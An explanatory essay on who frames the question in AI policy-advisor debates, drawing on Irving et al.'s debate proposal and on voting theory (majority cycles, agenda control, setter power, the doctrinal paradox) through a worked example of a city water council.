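# Who frames the question in structured debates between AI policy advisors

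## How a debate between AI advisors works and what its organiser decides

In a debate between AI advisors, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who then decides between them. The procedure comes from AI safety research on the general problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the version that later research builds on. Others have since considered using it in politics, with a legislator or official as the judge and two AI advisors arguing over a policy. The person, office or system that supplies the question is the question setter, and the claim or choice that the advisors argue over is the resolution.

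### The procedure

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

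Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only the single chain of objections that two strong opponents argued over, rather than a list of everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. This is why Irving and colleagues think a short debate can stand in for a very long analysis. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, however good Hawaii may be, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer.

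Whether the better answer tends to win depends mainly on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that condition as something to test.

They also meant the debate mainly as a way of training AI systems. They point out that after training, an agent can stop at the second step, once it has seen a question and answered it. Policy advice uses debate differently, because the official wants to hear the arguments and then act on them. Training also draws on a great many debates, so other verdicts can dilute the error from one poor question. A council that holds only one debate has no other verdicts to do this.

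### Why an official might want one

Officials often can't check the advice they get. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with climate policy. Someone who asked an AI system how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now, and followed its answer, would find out only after a century whether it was right. Bad advice would have done its damage by then. If two systems each propose a policy and criticise the other's, the user has a way to find flaws in both proposals today. Everitt and colleagues add that the winning answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. In their diagram of the procedure, the user's question is simply an input.

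Sometimes the evidence exists but the official lacks the time to read it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who must decide whether to raise the national minimum wage and cannot review every past increase. Two economists know the whole record, but one wants the raise and the other opposes it. The politician asks each for four supporting examples and checks all eight. Both can easily find four, so the examples alone don't show who has more evidence. The politician therefore announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries whose names have seven letters. An economist with 32 favourable cases can satisfy it more easily than one with 8, so the preference helps to reveal which side has more evidence.

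The politician began by wondering about the minimum wage, but this neat device measures only whether past increases went together with higher or lower productivity. The economists end up competing over that question, and no example either of them submits can bring poverty back into the debate.

Špecián's *Machine Advisors* (2024) makes a broader case for large language models (LLMs, AI systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing) as advisors to elected assemblies. Lay representatives struggle to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, and interest groups and professional peers put pressure on the experts. An advisor can mislead by leaving things out, even if everything it says is true. Špecián proposes debate to address this, because a rival advisor has reason to fill in the gaps. He doubts that debate alone is enough, because advice also carries value judgements,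 and he would add dissenting opinions.

He also wants to train representatives to write better queries. In his scheme, each member of the assembly could consult an AI advisor alone before deliberating and voting, so several hundred people would frame their own questions. No one would have the kind of power held by an office that writes a single resolution for everybody.

### Who supplies the answers

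In an open debate, the agents choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues use this form and count it among the reasons for optimism, since no agent has to defend a falsehood. In an assigned debate, someone tells each side what to defend, and experimenters often prefer this form because it lets them know which side is right. For instance, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote both competing statements and assigned the sides. Debate raised their human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, in which one AI advisor argues for one answer with no opponent, brought no gain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), one debater argues that a claim about COVID-19 or climate is true and the other argues that it is false. The judge may question either debater over three rounds,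 but the researchers' wording of the claim stays fixed.

Even when a debater can choose its stance, the choice may be narrow. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a debater picks one of two stances that the researchers wrote and must defend it until the end. The rules in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also limit the judge, whose job is to work out which of two supplied answers the question's author marked as correct. That makes sense for a reading test, which has an answer key, but a city deciding what to do about its water has none.

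The difference matters most when the question itself is flawed. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that successfully argues for ignorance, for example by showing that Alaska and Bali are too unlike each other to compare. A debater ordered to defend an assigned claim to the end can win only by arguing the resolution as given, even if it has excellent grounds for thinking the resolution is badly framed.

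### Three choices before anyone speaks

In a hypothetical case, a city is short of water and can raise prices, ration water, build a reservoir, or delay for a year. The council wants to hear two AI advisors debate the matter before it votes. Its staff write the motion, "Resolved: that the city build a reservoir", assign one advisor to each side, and attach a short briefing.

The resolution's wording suggests what the problem is as well as what to do about it. "Build a reservoir" implies that the city has too little supply, while "cut the city's use of water" would imply too much demand. The staff's sentence also leaves out the cost, the size and the land the water would cover. "Resolved: that the city borrow to flood the upper valley" could describe the same project, and a council that liked the original might balk at this version. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a change in description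 alone changes a decision.

The organiser also decides the option set, the policies that a debater may argue for and that can therefore win. Here it contains the reservoir and whatever happens if the council votes no. Raising prices and rationing no longer have advocates. The opposing advisor can still bring them up, and a good one will, perhaps by arguing that higher prices would close the gap sooner and for less money. If this convinces every member, the council rejects the reservoir, but prices stay where they are because the fallback, the policy that applies when a proposal fails, is to do nothing for now. Delay therefore returns as the automatic alternative to the reservoir, although no advisor had to defend it on its merits.

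The briefing determines the contested claims, which are the factual or value claims that the debaters may dispute. They must take everything else as given. Suppose the briefing forecasts that water demand will rise by a fifth in ten years, and the staff tell both advisors to work from that figure. The advisors can argue about building costs and the risk of drought, but they can't argue that higher prices would reduce demand below the forecast, which is probably the best reason to raise prices. The briefing can also put a value beyond dispute, for example by treating cheap water for every household as settled policy.

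In practice these choices overlap. One sentence set both the wording and the options, and the forecast hurt the pricing option at least as much as the resolution did. Distinguishing the choices is still useful because fixing one doesn't fix the others. A neutrally worded resolution about the reservoir would still leave out the other options, and a debate among all four options could still rely on a slanted forecast.

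### Content control and order control

Content control is power over which options or claims reach the agenda, and order control is power over the sequence in which people compare them or vote on them. Even with only four options, a question setter can form eleven different sets of at least two (six pairs, four sets of three, and the full list). If all four go forward, the council might compare two of them, set the winner against a third, and set that winner against the last. The council can run this sequence in twelve ways, since swapping the first two options makes no difference. Whether the choice among these twelve changes the result depends on how the council members rank the options.

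The staff's resolution fully determines what is debated, but it leaves no order to control because there is only one yes-or-no debate. If the council had asked for separate debates on the reservoir, prices and rationing, and promised to adopt the first proposal to win a majority, the order could have mattered a good deal.

Neither kind of control has much to do with fairness between the debaters. Irving and colleagues worry that speaking first or second might give one debater an advantage, and they suggest simultaneous statements or two debates with the order reversed. These measures would work just as well in the water case, but the two evenly matched advisors would still be arguing over a resolution that omits what may be the best policy.

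### An older idea about power

Political scientists worried about this long before anyone proposed AI advisors. E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) treats politics partly as a "conflict of conflicts", in which issues compete for space on a crowded agenda before anyone fights over them. As a result, Schattschneider wrote, "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He also held that organisation favours some conflicts over others, because organising costs money and richer groups can do more of it. A construction firm has good reason to make sure that the reservoir is debated, while households that would rather pay a little more for water probably have no office or spokesman.

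"Supreme" may overstate the staff's power. They have much less power than the word suggests if the council can amend the resolution or send it back, but more if members see the staff's draft only on the day of the debate.

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has two faces, and that the political scientists of their day saw only the one that shows in open decisions. The other is the power to keep an issue from being decided at all. In 1963 they described "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Someone who studied only open decisions would find nothing wrong in a transcript of the reservoir debate, since both advisors argue well, the council listens, and the transcript need not show that pricing was ever a possible option.

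*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the idea for failing to separate covert control from a general bias that nobody in particular directs. Staff might drop the pricing option because the mayor telephoned them, or because no one in that city has ever seriously proposed it. The resolution would be the same either way, but one could hold a person to account only for the telephone call. The paper adds that the concept is of little use for empirical study. Debates are slightly easier to study than most cases, since an investigator can compare the written resolution with the staff's earlier list of four options and see what was dropped. That comparison can't reveal options that never reached the list, such as buying water from a neighbouring city.

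### Who picks the claim

Designs for policy debates can give these decisions only a line. The economist Robin Hanson sketches one such design in *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Unlike in the water case, the debaters are people and the AI is the judge. Hanson thinks that LLMs repeat the conventional wisdom on policy when asked simply, but have also learned most of the expert findings that conflict with it. Debaters could point the LLM to those findings and make it address the conflict.

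In Hanson's draft, somebody first picks a "resolved" policy claim, two debaters who agree to debate it, and an LLM to judge. The debaters and the LLM each write an initial position of perhaps 100 words, possibly with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, and the LLM responds with its own analysis and a new position. After three such cycles, the LLM gives a verdict. Hanson specifies lengths and deadlines for the arguments, but his only rule for choosing the claim is that both debaters agree to debate it.

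That agreement is a check, since a debater who thinks the claim is loaded can refuse it, but it protects only the participants. An opponent of the reservoir might accept the staff's resolution and win without advancing the pricing option. Hanson also suggests first training the LLM on a framework that all participants accept, such as economic efficiency, so that they don't have to argue about it again. In the water case, this would remove a value claim from the debate, and the objection that higher prices fall hardest on poor households might no longer count for much. Readers who replied to the post objected instead to the LLM judge, arguing that debaters could manipulate it and that people already accuse LLMs of bias.

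Other systems leave the choice to a single participant or a machine. On DebateArt, a website for debates between its users, whoever starts a debate supplies the topic, may add definitions, special rules and limits on scope, and may also choose which side to argue, as *Debatrix* (2024) describes. Nobody has to accept the challenge. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a system for refining hypotheses, an AI agent does part of this work. At the request of a coordinating "Game Master", the agent identifies the key components to debate and assigns points to the debating agents. Another agent then reads the debate and draws the conclusion. If a council's staff used a similar tool to prepare the water debate, software would choose the contested claims before any member had read the material.

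## What voting theory proves about choosing the options and their order

Suppose the council in the water case has three legislators, Ahmed, Brandt and Costa, and two votes carry any decision. After reading the briefing and hearing the advisors, each has a settled ranking of the four options.

| Legislator | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | ration | price | delay | build |
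| Brandt | build | ration | price | delay |
| Costa | price | delay | build | ration |

Each ranking is perfectly orderly, but the council as a whole doesn't have one. If the members compare two options at a time and vote for whichever they like better, the six possible contests come out like this:

| Contest | Winner | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| ration or price | ration | Ahmed, Brandt |
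| ration or delay | ration | Ahmed, Brandt |
| build or ration | build | Brandt, Costa |
| price or build | price | Ahmed, Costa |
| delay or build | delay | Ahmed, Costa |
| price or delay | price | all three |

A majority of the council prefers ration to price, price to build, and build to ration. This is a majority cycle, so the council has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others one against one. Each option beats one other, so whoever picks the pair can pick the winner.

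Under the staff's resolution, "that the city build a reservoir", the council chooses between building and the fallback, which is delay. Delay wins by two votes to one, although all three members would rather raise the price of water than delay. The advisor who opposed the reservoir won fairly, because most of the council prefers delay to building. But a question setter who privately wanted delay could have secured it with the same resolution.

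The fallback also limits the question setter. If delay is always one side of the contest, a single yes-or-no debate can end in price, ration or delay, depending on what the resolution proposes, but not in the reservoir. Someone who wants the reservoir needs a different fallback or more than one vote.

### Putting all four options in order

Debating every option does not always solve the problem. Suppose a council votes on price against ration, then the winner against build, then that winner against delay, and two AI advisors argue before each vote. Ration beats price, build beats ration, and delay beats build. The council ends with delay again, even though all three members prefer price to delay.

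The members in this story vote sincerely, choosing the option they prefer at each step and ignoring what comes next. Strategic voters work backwards from the last vote, where they know that ration would beat delay and delay would beat build. The middle vote between ration and build is therefore really a choice between ration and delay. Ahmed and Brandt prefer ration, so they both vote for it, even though Brandt has to vote against the reservoir, her favourite. By the same reasoning, the opening vote is a choice between price and ration, and ration wins. By voting strategically, the council avoids an outcome that everyone dislikes.

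The order still matters. The council can compare all the options in twelve different orders, and under strategic voting the outcome depends entirely on which option enters last.

| Option that enters last | Outcomes of the three orders, sincere voting | Outcome of all three, strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| delay | delay, price, ration | ration |
| build | build, build, build | price |
| price | price, price, ration | ration |
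| ration | ration, ration, ration | build |

With sincere voters, someone who controls the order can make any of the four options win. With strategic voters, they can only make ration, price or build win. Delay can't win because price covers it, meaning that a majority prefers price to delay, and ration, the only option that beats price, also beats delay. A setter who wants the reservoir should schedule ration last, even though this seems to favour rationing. Price and delay would both lose that final vote, so the members know that the real choice is between ration and build, which build wins.

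In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) asked what happens when nobody has a monopoly over the agenda and the agenda itself has to be an equilibrium. For a wide class of voting rules, they found that the possible outcomes are exactly those that some agenda containing every option would produce. In the water case, with votes taken in this way, opening up the agenda would rule out the outcome that everyone dislikes but leave ration, price and build all possible.

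Strategic voting protects the council less well under other procedures. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, pointed out that the reassuring results about strategic voters covered only amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote goes on to meet the next option, as above. Actual agendas in legislatures and committees, notably in the US Congress, often take other forms. When they included all the types that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda had more influence, even with strategic voting. They also proved theorems on the limits of that influence.

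A council uses one of these other types when it debates the reservoir, price and rationing separately and adopts the first proposal to win a majority. If delay is the fallback when all three fail, strategic members adopt whichever proposal they debate first in five of the six possible orders. The exception is price, then rationing, then the reservoir, which ends in rationing. The reservoir would lose a straight vote against delay, but it wins if it comes first because Brandt and Costa can see that rejecting it leads to rationing, which both like less.

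Even delay can win this way. Suppose a price rise is already in place and will stand if every vote fails. The setter announces votes on delay, the reservoir and rationing, in that order, stopping at the first option to pass. Rationing would beat the price rise in the last vote, so members would prefer to stop at the reservoir. Ahmed and Costa foresee this and vote for delay in the first round. The council ends up with delay even though all three members are well informed and prefer the price rise to it.

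### How far a sequence of votes can travel

A water plan can combine any price with any size of reservoir, so the possible plans form a plane, and adding a third issue makes it a space. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority voting in such spaces, assuming that each voter has an ideal point and likes policies less the further they lie from it. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a policy that no other policy can beat. McKelvey proved that when there is none, an agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences and faces sincere voters can use a series of majority votes to move from any policy to any other, including one far from what any voter wants.

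With three voters, the ideal points form a triangle on the plane. Reflecting any policy inside the triangle across the side that joins two voters gives a point exactly as far from both of them as the original. A point just short of this mirror image is slightly closer to both, so they vote for it. The policy now lies outside the triangle, and reflecting it across another side, with a different pair in favour, moves it further out. Each vote gives two people a small improvement, while the third may lose a great deal.

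Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978) extended the result to a much wider class of preferences, requiring only that they be differentiable, which roughly means that a voter's satisfaction changes smoothly with the policy. He also gave conditions under which the policy can move along a continuous path where each point beats the earlier ones. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs.

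McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that virtually all policies belong to one cycle, assuming only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey added that a setter can generally design agendas that reach almost any policy, even a "Pareto dominated" one, which everyone likes less than some other available policy. Delay in the water case is a small example.

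These theorems show what is possible and are not forecasts. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions a setter needs to be all-powerful. She must know the other members' preferences. The members must vote sincerely and be willing to vote for improvements so small that they can barely tell the options apart. The setter must also be free to bring in the status quo at the start and to call as many votes as she likes, with proposals as far apart as she likes.

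Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last in the voting order. The final vote is then between the status quo and one other option, so no other option can win unless it beats the status quo directly. Feld and colleagues conclude that a setter under this rule can do no better than pick her favourite among the policies that would beat the status quo and offer it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. In the water case, putting delay last prevents the reservoir from winning under either kind of voting, as the table of orders shows.

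Feld and colleagues also measured how hard it is for a setter to move policy away from the centre of opinion. They used the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. Its position marks the rough centre of opinion. The smaller the yolk, the more steps a setter needs to move policy away from the centre, while moving towards it stays easy. If council members broadly agree, McKelvey's setter might need a long string of votes on proposals that swing wildly back and forth across the space, which the council would presumably notice. Political scientists also dispute how often, if ever, real legislatures have voting cycles.

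### A setter who chooses the next question after each vote

Much of the older work assumes that the setter announces the whole agenda in advance. A council's staff may instead schedule one debate, see how it comes out, and then write the next resolution. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of control. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter proposes a replacement for the policy that stands, and a majority accepts or rejects it. The policy standing after the last round takes effect. The voters are strategic, and neither they nor the setter can make binding promises.

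Their opening example has the same three rankings as the water case. Suppose price is the initial fallback and the setter has three rounds. She ranks delay first, then build, ration and price.

In the last round she proposes her favourite among the options that would pass. If price still stands, only ration can beat it, so she proposes ration. If ration stands, she proposes build. If build stands, price and delay could both beat it, so she proposes delay, which she prefers. Everyone can work this out in advance.

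In the second round, if ration stands, the setter proposes build. If the members reject it, the last round will end in build. If they accept it, the last round will end in delay. Ahmed and Costa prefer delay to build, so they accept. If price still stands, the setter proposes ration, and by similar reasoning the council ends with build.

She therefore opens by proposing ration against price. Accepting it leads to delay and rejecting it leads to build. Ahmed and Costa both prefer delay to build, so they vote for ration. Costa is right to do this even though he is voting for his least favourite option over his favourite. After three rounds the council has delay. With only one round it would have ended at ration, and with two at build.

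If the same setter had to announce a fixed amendment agenda in advance, strategic voters would limit her to the reservoir, her second choice. Feld and colleagues assumed that voters who see the proposals one at a time have no real alternative to voting sincerely. In Ali and colleagues' model, voters do look ahead, but it doesn't help them. All three voters would gain if they could jointly promise to keep price, but Ahmed and Brandt would break that promise in the last round, when ration is on offer.

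Ali and colleagues prove that this works whenever the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If there are also finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter gets her favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback. With n options, she needs at most n − 1 rounds. If the situation isn't manipulable, there are some initial fallbacks from which she can't get her favourite.

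With the same council, the setter can also fail to get her first choice. Suppose she ranks the options ration, build, price, delay, and the fallback is build. Only price and delay can beat build, and she likes both less, so she leaves it in place. She could get ration if she could commit to proposing ration now and price next, because Ahmed and Brandt would accept ration once they saw that rejecting it meant ending with price. Without a commitment, members wouldn't believe the threat, since they know she'd rather keep the reservoir than propose price. Making the staff publish a binding schedule of debates as a safeguard would therefore restrain the setter who wants delay but help the one who wants ration.

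For finite lists of options, manipulability depends on the preferences, and Ali and colleagues note that it won't always hold. It almost always holds when policies vary continuously along three or more dimensions and voters judge them by distance from an ideal point. In one dimension it generally fails, because the setter can't improve on any policy between her own ideal and the middle voter's. In two dimensions it fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. The setter therefore has a reason to bundle issues. If a council is arguing only about the price of water, for example, she might write a resolution that also covers reservoir size and garden watering, including matters on which she's already content.

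Allowing the policy to include transfers of money between members' districts has a similar effect. Almost anything becomes manipulable, and three rounds are enough under any voting rule that requires a two-thirds majority or less.

The setter's power also depends on deadlines. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with research in which unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter. She does best with a moderate number of rounds, so she gains from inventing a deadline where none exists.

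The result holds even when members' ideal points are close together and the setter's is far away. It is compatible with Feld and colleagues' work because the setter may need many rounds. In Ali and colleagues' model, the outcome is the end of a chain in which each policy would beat the one before it, and Feld and colleagues showed that such chains get long when they lead away from a compact centre. A staff with five debates to schedule therefore has much less power than one with fifty, at least when there is no money to distribute. The setter also has to know how every member ranks the policies, and staff who write resolutions usually have only a rough idea.

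### What protects a council, and at what price

The voting order does not affect the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner. If Costa came to prefer ration to build, ration would beat every other option and win all twelve sequences, whether members voted sincerely or strategically. When voters' preferences line up along a single dimension, an option in the middle is usually a Condorcet winner. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure that finds this winner in one round of voting, in a simple setting where everybody knows each member's ideal point. The paper leaves the harder case, in which members keep their ideal points private, for later work.

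In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) argue that this protection has a downside. They study a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns about each policy only by trying it. An environment is "agenda-independent" if no change of agenda could ever alter the choice, which requires a Condorcet winner at every stage. They prove that every such environment is "prone to special-interest capture", meaning that if a lobby pushes its policy through in some period, the committee never uses that policy fewer times in total than it otherwise would have, and at some point has used it more.

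Suppose the city tries one water measure a year for three years. Without lobbying, the council would choose rationing in the first year, find it unpleasant, and then choose higher prices twice. A company that sells smart meters wants higher prices and persuades the council to adopt them in the first year instead. Members now revise their opinion of pricing, but they have learned nothing new about the other options. Rationing was the Condorcet winner before, so it still beats every other untried option, and the council's next choice must be either pricing or rationing. If it chooses pricing, the company already has two years of higher prices. If it chooses rationing, it enters the last year having tried the same two measures as it would have without the lobbying, so it chooses pricing. Either way, the company gets at least as many years of higher prices as it would have without lobbying.

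Without a Condorcet winner, trying pricing early can reduce the total time it is in force. The trial might shift opinions so that a third measure wins the next vote and a fourth wins the one after, leaving the company with one year of pricing instead of two.

"Prone to capture" here means that lobbying never backfires, not that it is cheap or likely to succeed. Anesi and Yu assume that the lobby has the means to get its way at some point. Their theorem also doesn't establish the converse, so an environment that a setter can manipulate may be just as open to lobbyists. And a council that holds one debate about one decision has no later rounds for a lobby to worry about. The result is a good reason to distrust any claim that fixing the agenda rules makes a committee safe from influence, but it does little to justify leaving the agenda open to manipulation.

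Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, looked for ways to let members set the list of options themselves without giving anyone a reason to manipulate it. If members submit their rankings of all admissible options at the same time as their proposals for the list, a large class of voting rules resists manipulation, although some of these rules produce a stalemate when members' rankings conflict in certain ways, for instance in a cycle. If members settle the list before anyone asks for their rankings, the standard condition for preventing manipulation, together with a very weak further requirement, leaves only a rule that declares all options equally good. This suggests that a council could collect its members' rankings before the staff cut the list down. Someone still has to decide which options are admissible, and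 Vannucci leaves that to a separate procedure.

### One proposal and a fallback

In the water council, nobody could exploit the order of votes without a cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, described a kind of power that needs no cycle. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it in a single vote. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, which the official doesn't control. Romer and Rosenthal assume that everyone knows everything relevant and that the official wants the largest budget that can pass.

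Suppose that the voter whose support decides the matter wants to spend 50 million on water, and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. The fallback is 10 million and the setter wants 100. A budget of 10 is 40 short of the voter's ideal, and a budget of 90 is 40 over it, so the voter will accept anything up to 90. The setter proposes 90 and gets it. (Romer and Rosenthal let an indifferent voter say yes. Otherwise she'd ask for slightly less.)

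| Fallback | What the setter gets | Distance from the voter's ideal of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 |

With a fallback of 45, the setter gets only 55, although neither her preferences nor the voter's have changed. Once the fallback reaches the voter's ideal, she can do no better than leave it in place. Below that point, the lower the fallback, the larger the budget the voter will accept to avoid it.

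The exact figures assume that the voter minds overspending and underspending equally. A voter who minds each million of overspending twice as much as a million of underspending would accept no more than 70 million against a fallback of 10 million, and no more than 52.5 million against a fallback of 45 million. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, when the same tax rules apply to the fallback and the proposal, lowering a fallback that is below the middle voter's ideal never reduces the approved budget and can raise it. They concluded that voters can be better off when an official may spend some money without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. If the law let the water agency spend 45 million on its own authority, the final budget would be 55 million. If the agency needed consent for everything beyond 10 million, the budget would be 90 million, which is further from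 the deciding voter's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon's school budget votes as a test of the model.

Two AI advisors could honestly debate the resolution "that the city spend 90 million on water." One would show that 10 million leaves the pipes leaking, and the other would show that 90 million pays for capacity the city doesn't need. Both might even agree that 50 million would be best. The voter would be well informed but would still have to choose between 90 million and 10 million. Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model already know everything a perfect debate could teach them, and that knowledge doesn't lower the budget.

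Debate could help the voter if rejection led to a new proposal. The voter could then hold out for something nearer 50, and the advisor on the negative side would have good reason to recommend doing so. Romer and Rosenthal rule this out by assuming a single vote and no competing proposals, and their result depends mostly on that assumption. A council therefore resembles their model less if it can amend the resolution or ask for another one before the fallback takes effect.

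### One official instead of a legislature

Many proposals for AI debate have a single judge, such as a minister or a city manager. Suppose the manager ranks price first, then ration, build and delay. Price wins every comparison it enters, so all twelve possible sequences end in price. Real-time control doesn't change the result either. If price is already the fallback, a setter who prefers delay can propose alternatives until the deadline, and the manager will refuse them all.

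Vannucci divides an agenda into its content, meaning the options on it, and its structure, meaning the rule for going through them. These correspond roughly to content control and order control. He treats it as well known that control of the structure is "virtually inconsequential" when the preferences that decide the matter are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Control of the content can still change the outcome. Vannucci has in mind rules that give a group a consistent ranking, and a single person with a consistent ranking is the simplest case.

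Of the eleven possible option sets, seven include price, and the manager chooses it from all of them. Three of the other four include ration, and the manager chooses ration from those. The last set contains only build and delay, and the manager chooses build. A setter who controls the content can get the manager's third choice by leaving out price and ration, without saying anything false about either. She can't get delay from any set, because the manager likes it least. To get delay, she has to prevent the debate so that the fallback takes effect without a decision, which is the form of power that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind.

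Romer and Rosenthal's model also applies unchanged to the manager, who is the deciding voter. A setter who offers 90 against a fallback of 10 will get 90.

The two kinds of judge therefore need different safeguards. Rotating or randomising the order of comparisons could help in a legislature with a cycle, but it wouldn't help a manager with a firm ranking. The risk for the manager is that someone can add an option to the list. If each member of an assembly consults an AI advisor separately, as Špecián suggests, the members must still eventually vote together, and whoever schedules that vote has the powers described above, including control of the order.

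All of this assumes that the manager's ranking is stable. A manager who has never thought about water policy may form a ranking only while listening to the debates, and might form a different one if the debates came in another order. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

Even a thoughtful and consistent manager can have cyclic preferences. Suppose the manager judges the options on public cost, security of supply and economic efficiency, and always picks whichever of two options does better on more of these tests. From best to worst, the options might rank as ration, price, delay, build on cost; build, ration, price, delay on security; and price, delay, build, ration on efficiency. These are the same rankings as those of Ahmed, Brandt and Costa. If the manager compares price with ration, then the winner with build, then that winner with delay, the final choice is delay,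 even though price does better than delay on all three tests.

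## What theory proves about choosing which claims are voted on

A council may want to know whether to build a reservoir and why. Its staff could then ask the advisors to debate the claims that the decision depends on. Suppose all three legislators agree that the city should build the reservoir if and only if it would keep the taps running through a drought and the city can pay for it. After the debate, they judge these two claims as follows.

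| Legislator | Would it work? | Can the city pay? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | yes | yes | yes |
| Ahmed | yes | no | no |
| Costa | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The council builds the reservoir if its members vote on the two claims and act on the results, but not if they vote on the resolution. Each member's views are consistent and the same in both cases. When the council voted on whole policies, no single vote against delay could produce a reservoir, but the staff can now get one built by having members vote on the reasons for it.

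### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes a lawsuit in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both. Another finds a contract but no breach. The third finds no contract, but thinks the defendant's conduct would have broken one (Slavkovik 2016, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*). Each finding has a majority, yet most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant loses if the court votes on each finding and wins if it votes on liability.

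*Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) gives the usual names for the two methods. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the reasons, and the conclusion follows logically from the results. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion.

Counting the possible votes gives a rough idea of how much room this leaves a question setter. Three members can pass both of two claims in 16 ways, and in six of those most members still oppose the proposal that needs both. The same conflict occurs in 42 of 64 ways with three necessary claims, and in 210 of 256 with four. These proportions would be probabilities only if members answered at random. In practice, someone who likes reservoirs will probably say yes to every claim in their favour, so the conflict should be rarer. Splitting a resolution into more claims also makes it harder for all of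 them to pass, but if they do, the result is weaker evidence that a majority wants the whole resolution.

A vote may even produce an outcome that nobody wants. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a hypothetical employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

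| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three employees oppose the sacrifice, but a vote on the reasons would impose it on them. This can't happen with only two reasons, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who accepts both and so supports the sacrifice. With three reasons, the majorities may have no member in common.

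Splitting can also defeat a popular proposal. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a group considering whether to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of its members oppose the change, a third support it because of gender equality, and a third because of personal autonomy. Two thirds want the change, but each reason for it would lose two to one in a separate vote. So a setter who wants a proposal to pass benefits from splitting it if it depends on several claims all being true, and from keeping it whole if any one of several reasons would be enough.

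### Bundling and order

Bundling means joining several issues into one. If the staff ask whether "the reservoir would work and the city can pay for it", the council votes no by two to one, although it would have said yes to each half separately. In the company, joining any two of the three claims blocks the sacrifice, because only one employee accepts both. Bundling with "or" has the opposite effect, so "the law violates either equality or autonomy" would pass even though each half would fail separately.

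Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, calls two agendas equivalent if the answers to either settle the same set of propositions. A bundled list can be equivalent to an unbundled one. Instead of asking the two water questions, for example, the staff could list the four possible combinations: it would work and the city can pay, it would work but the city can't pay, and so on. Brandt, Ahmed and Costa each accept a different combination, so majority voting rejects all four, although one of them must be true.

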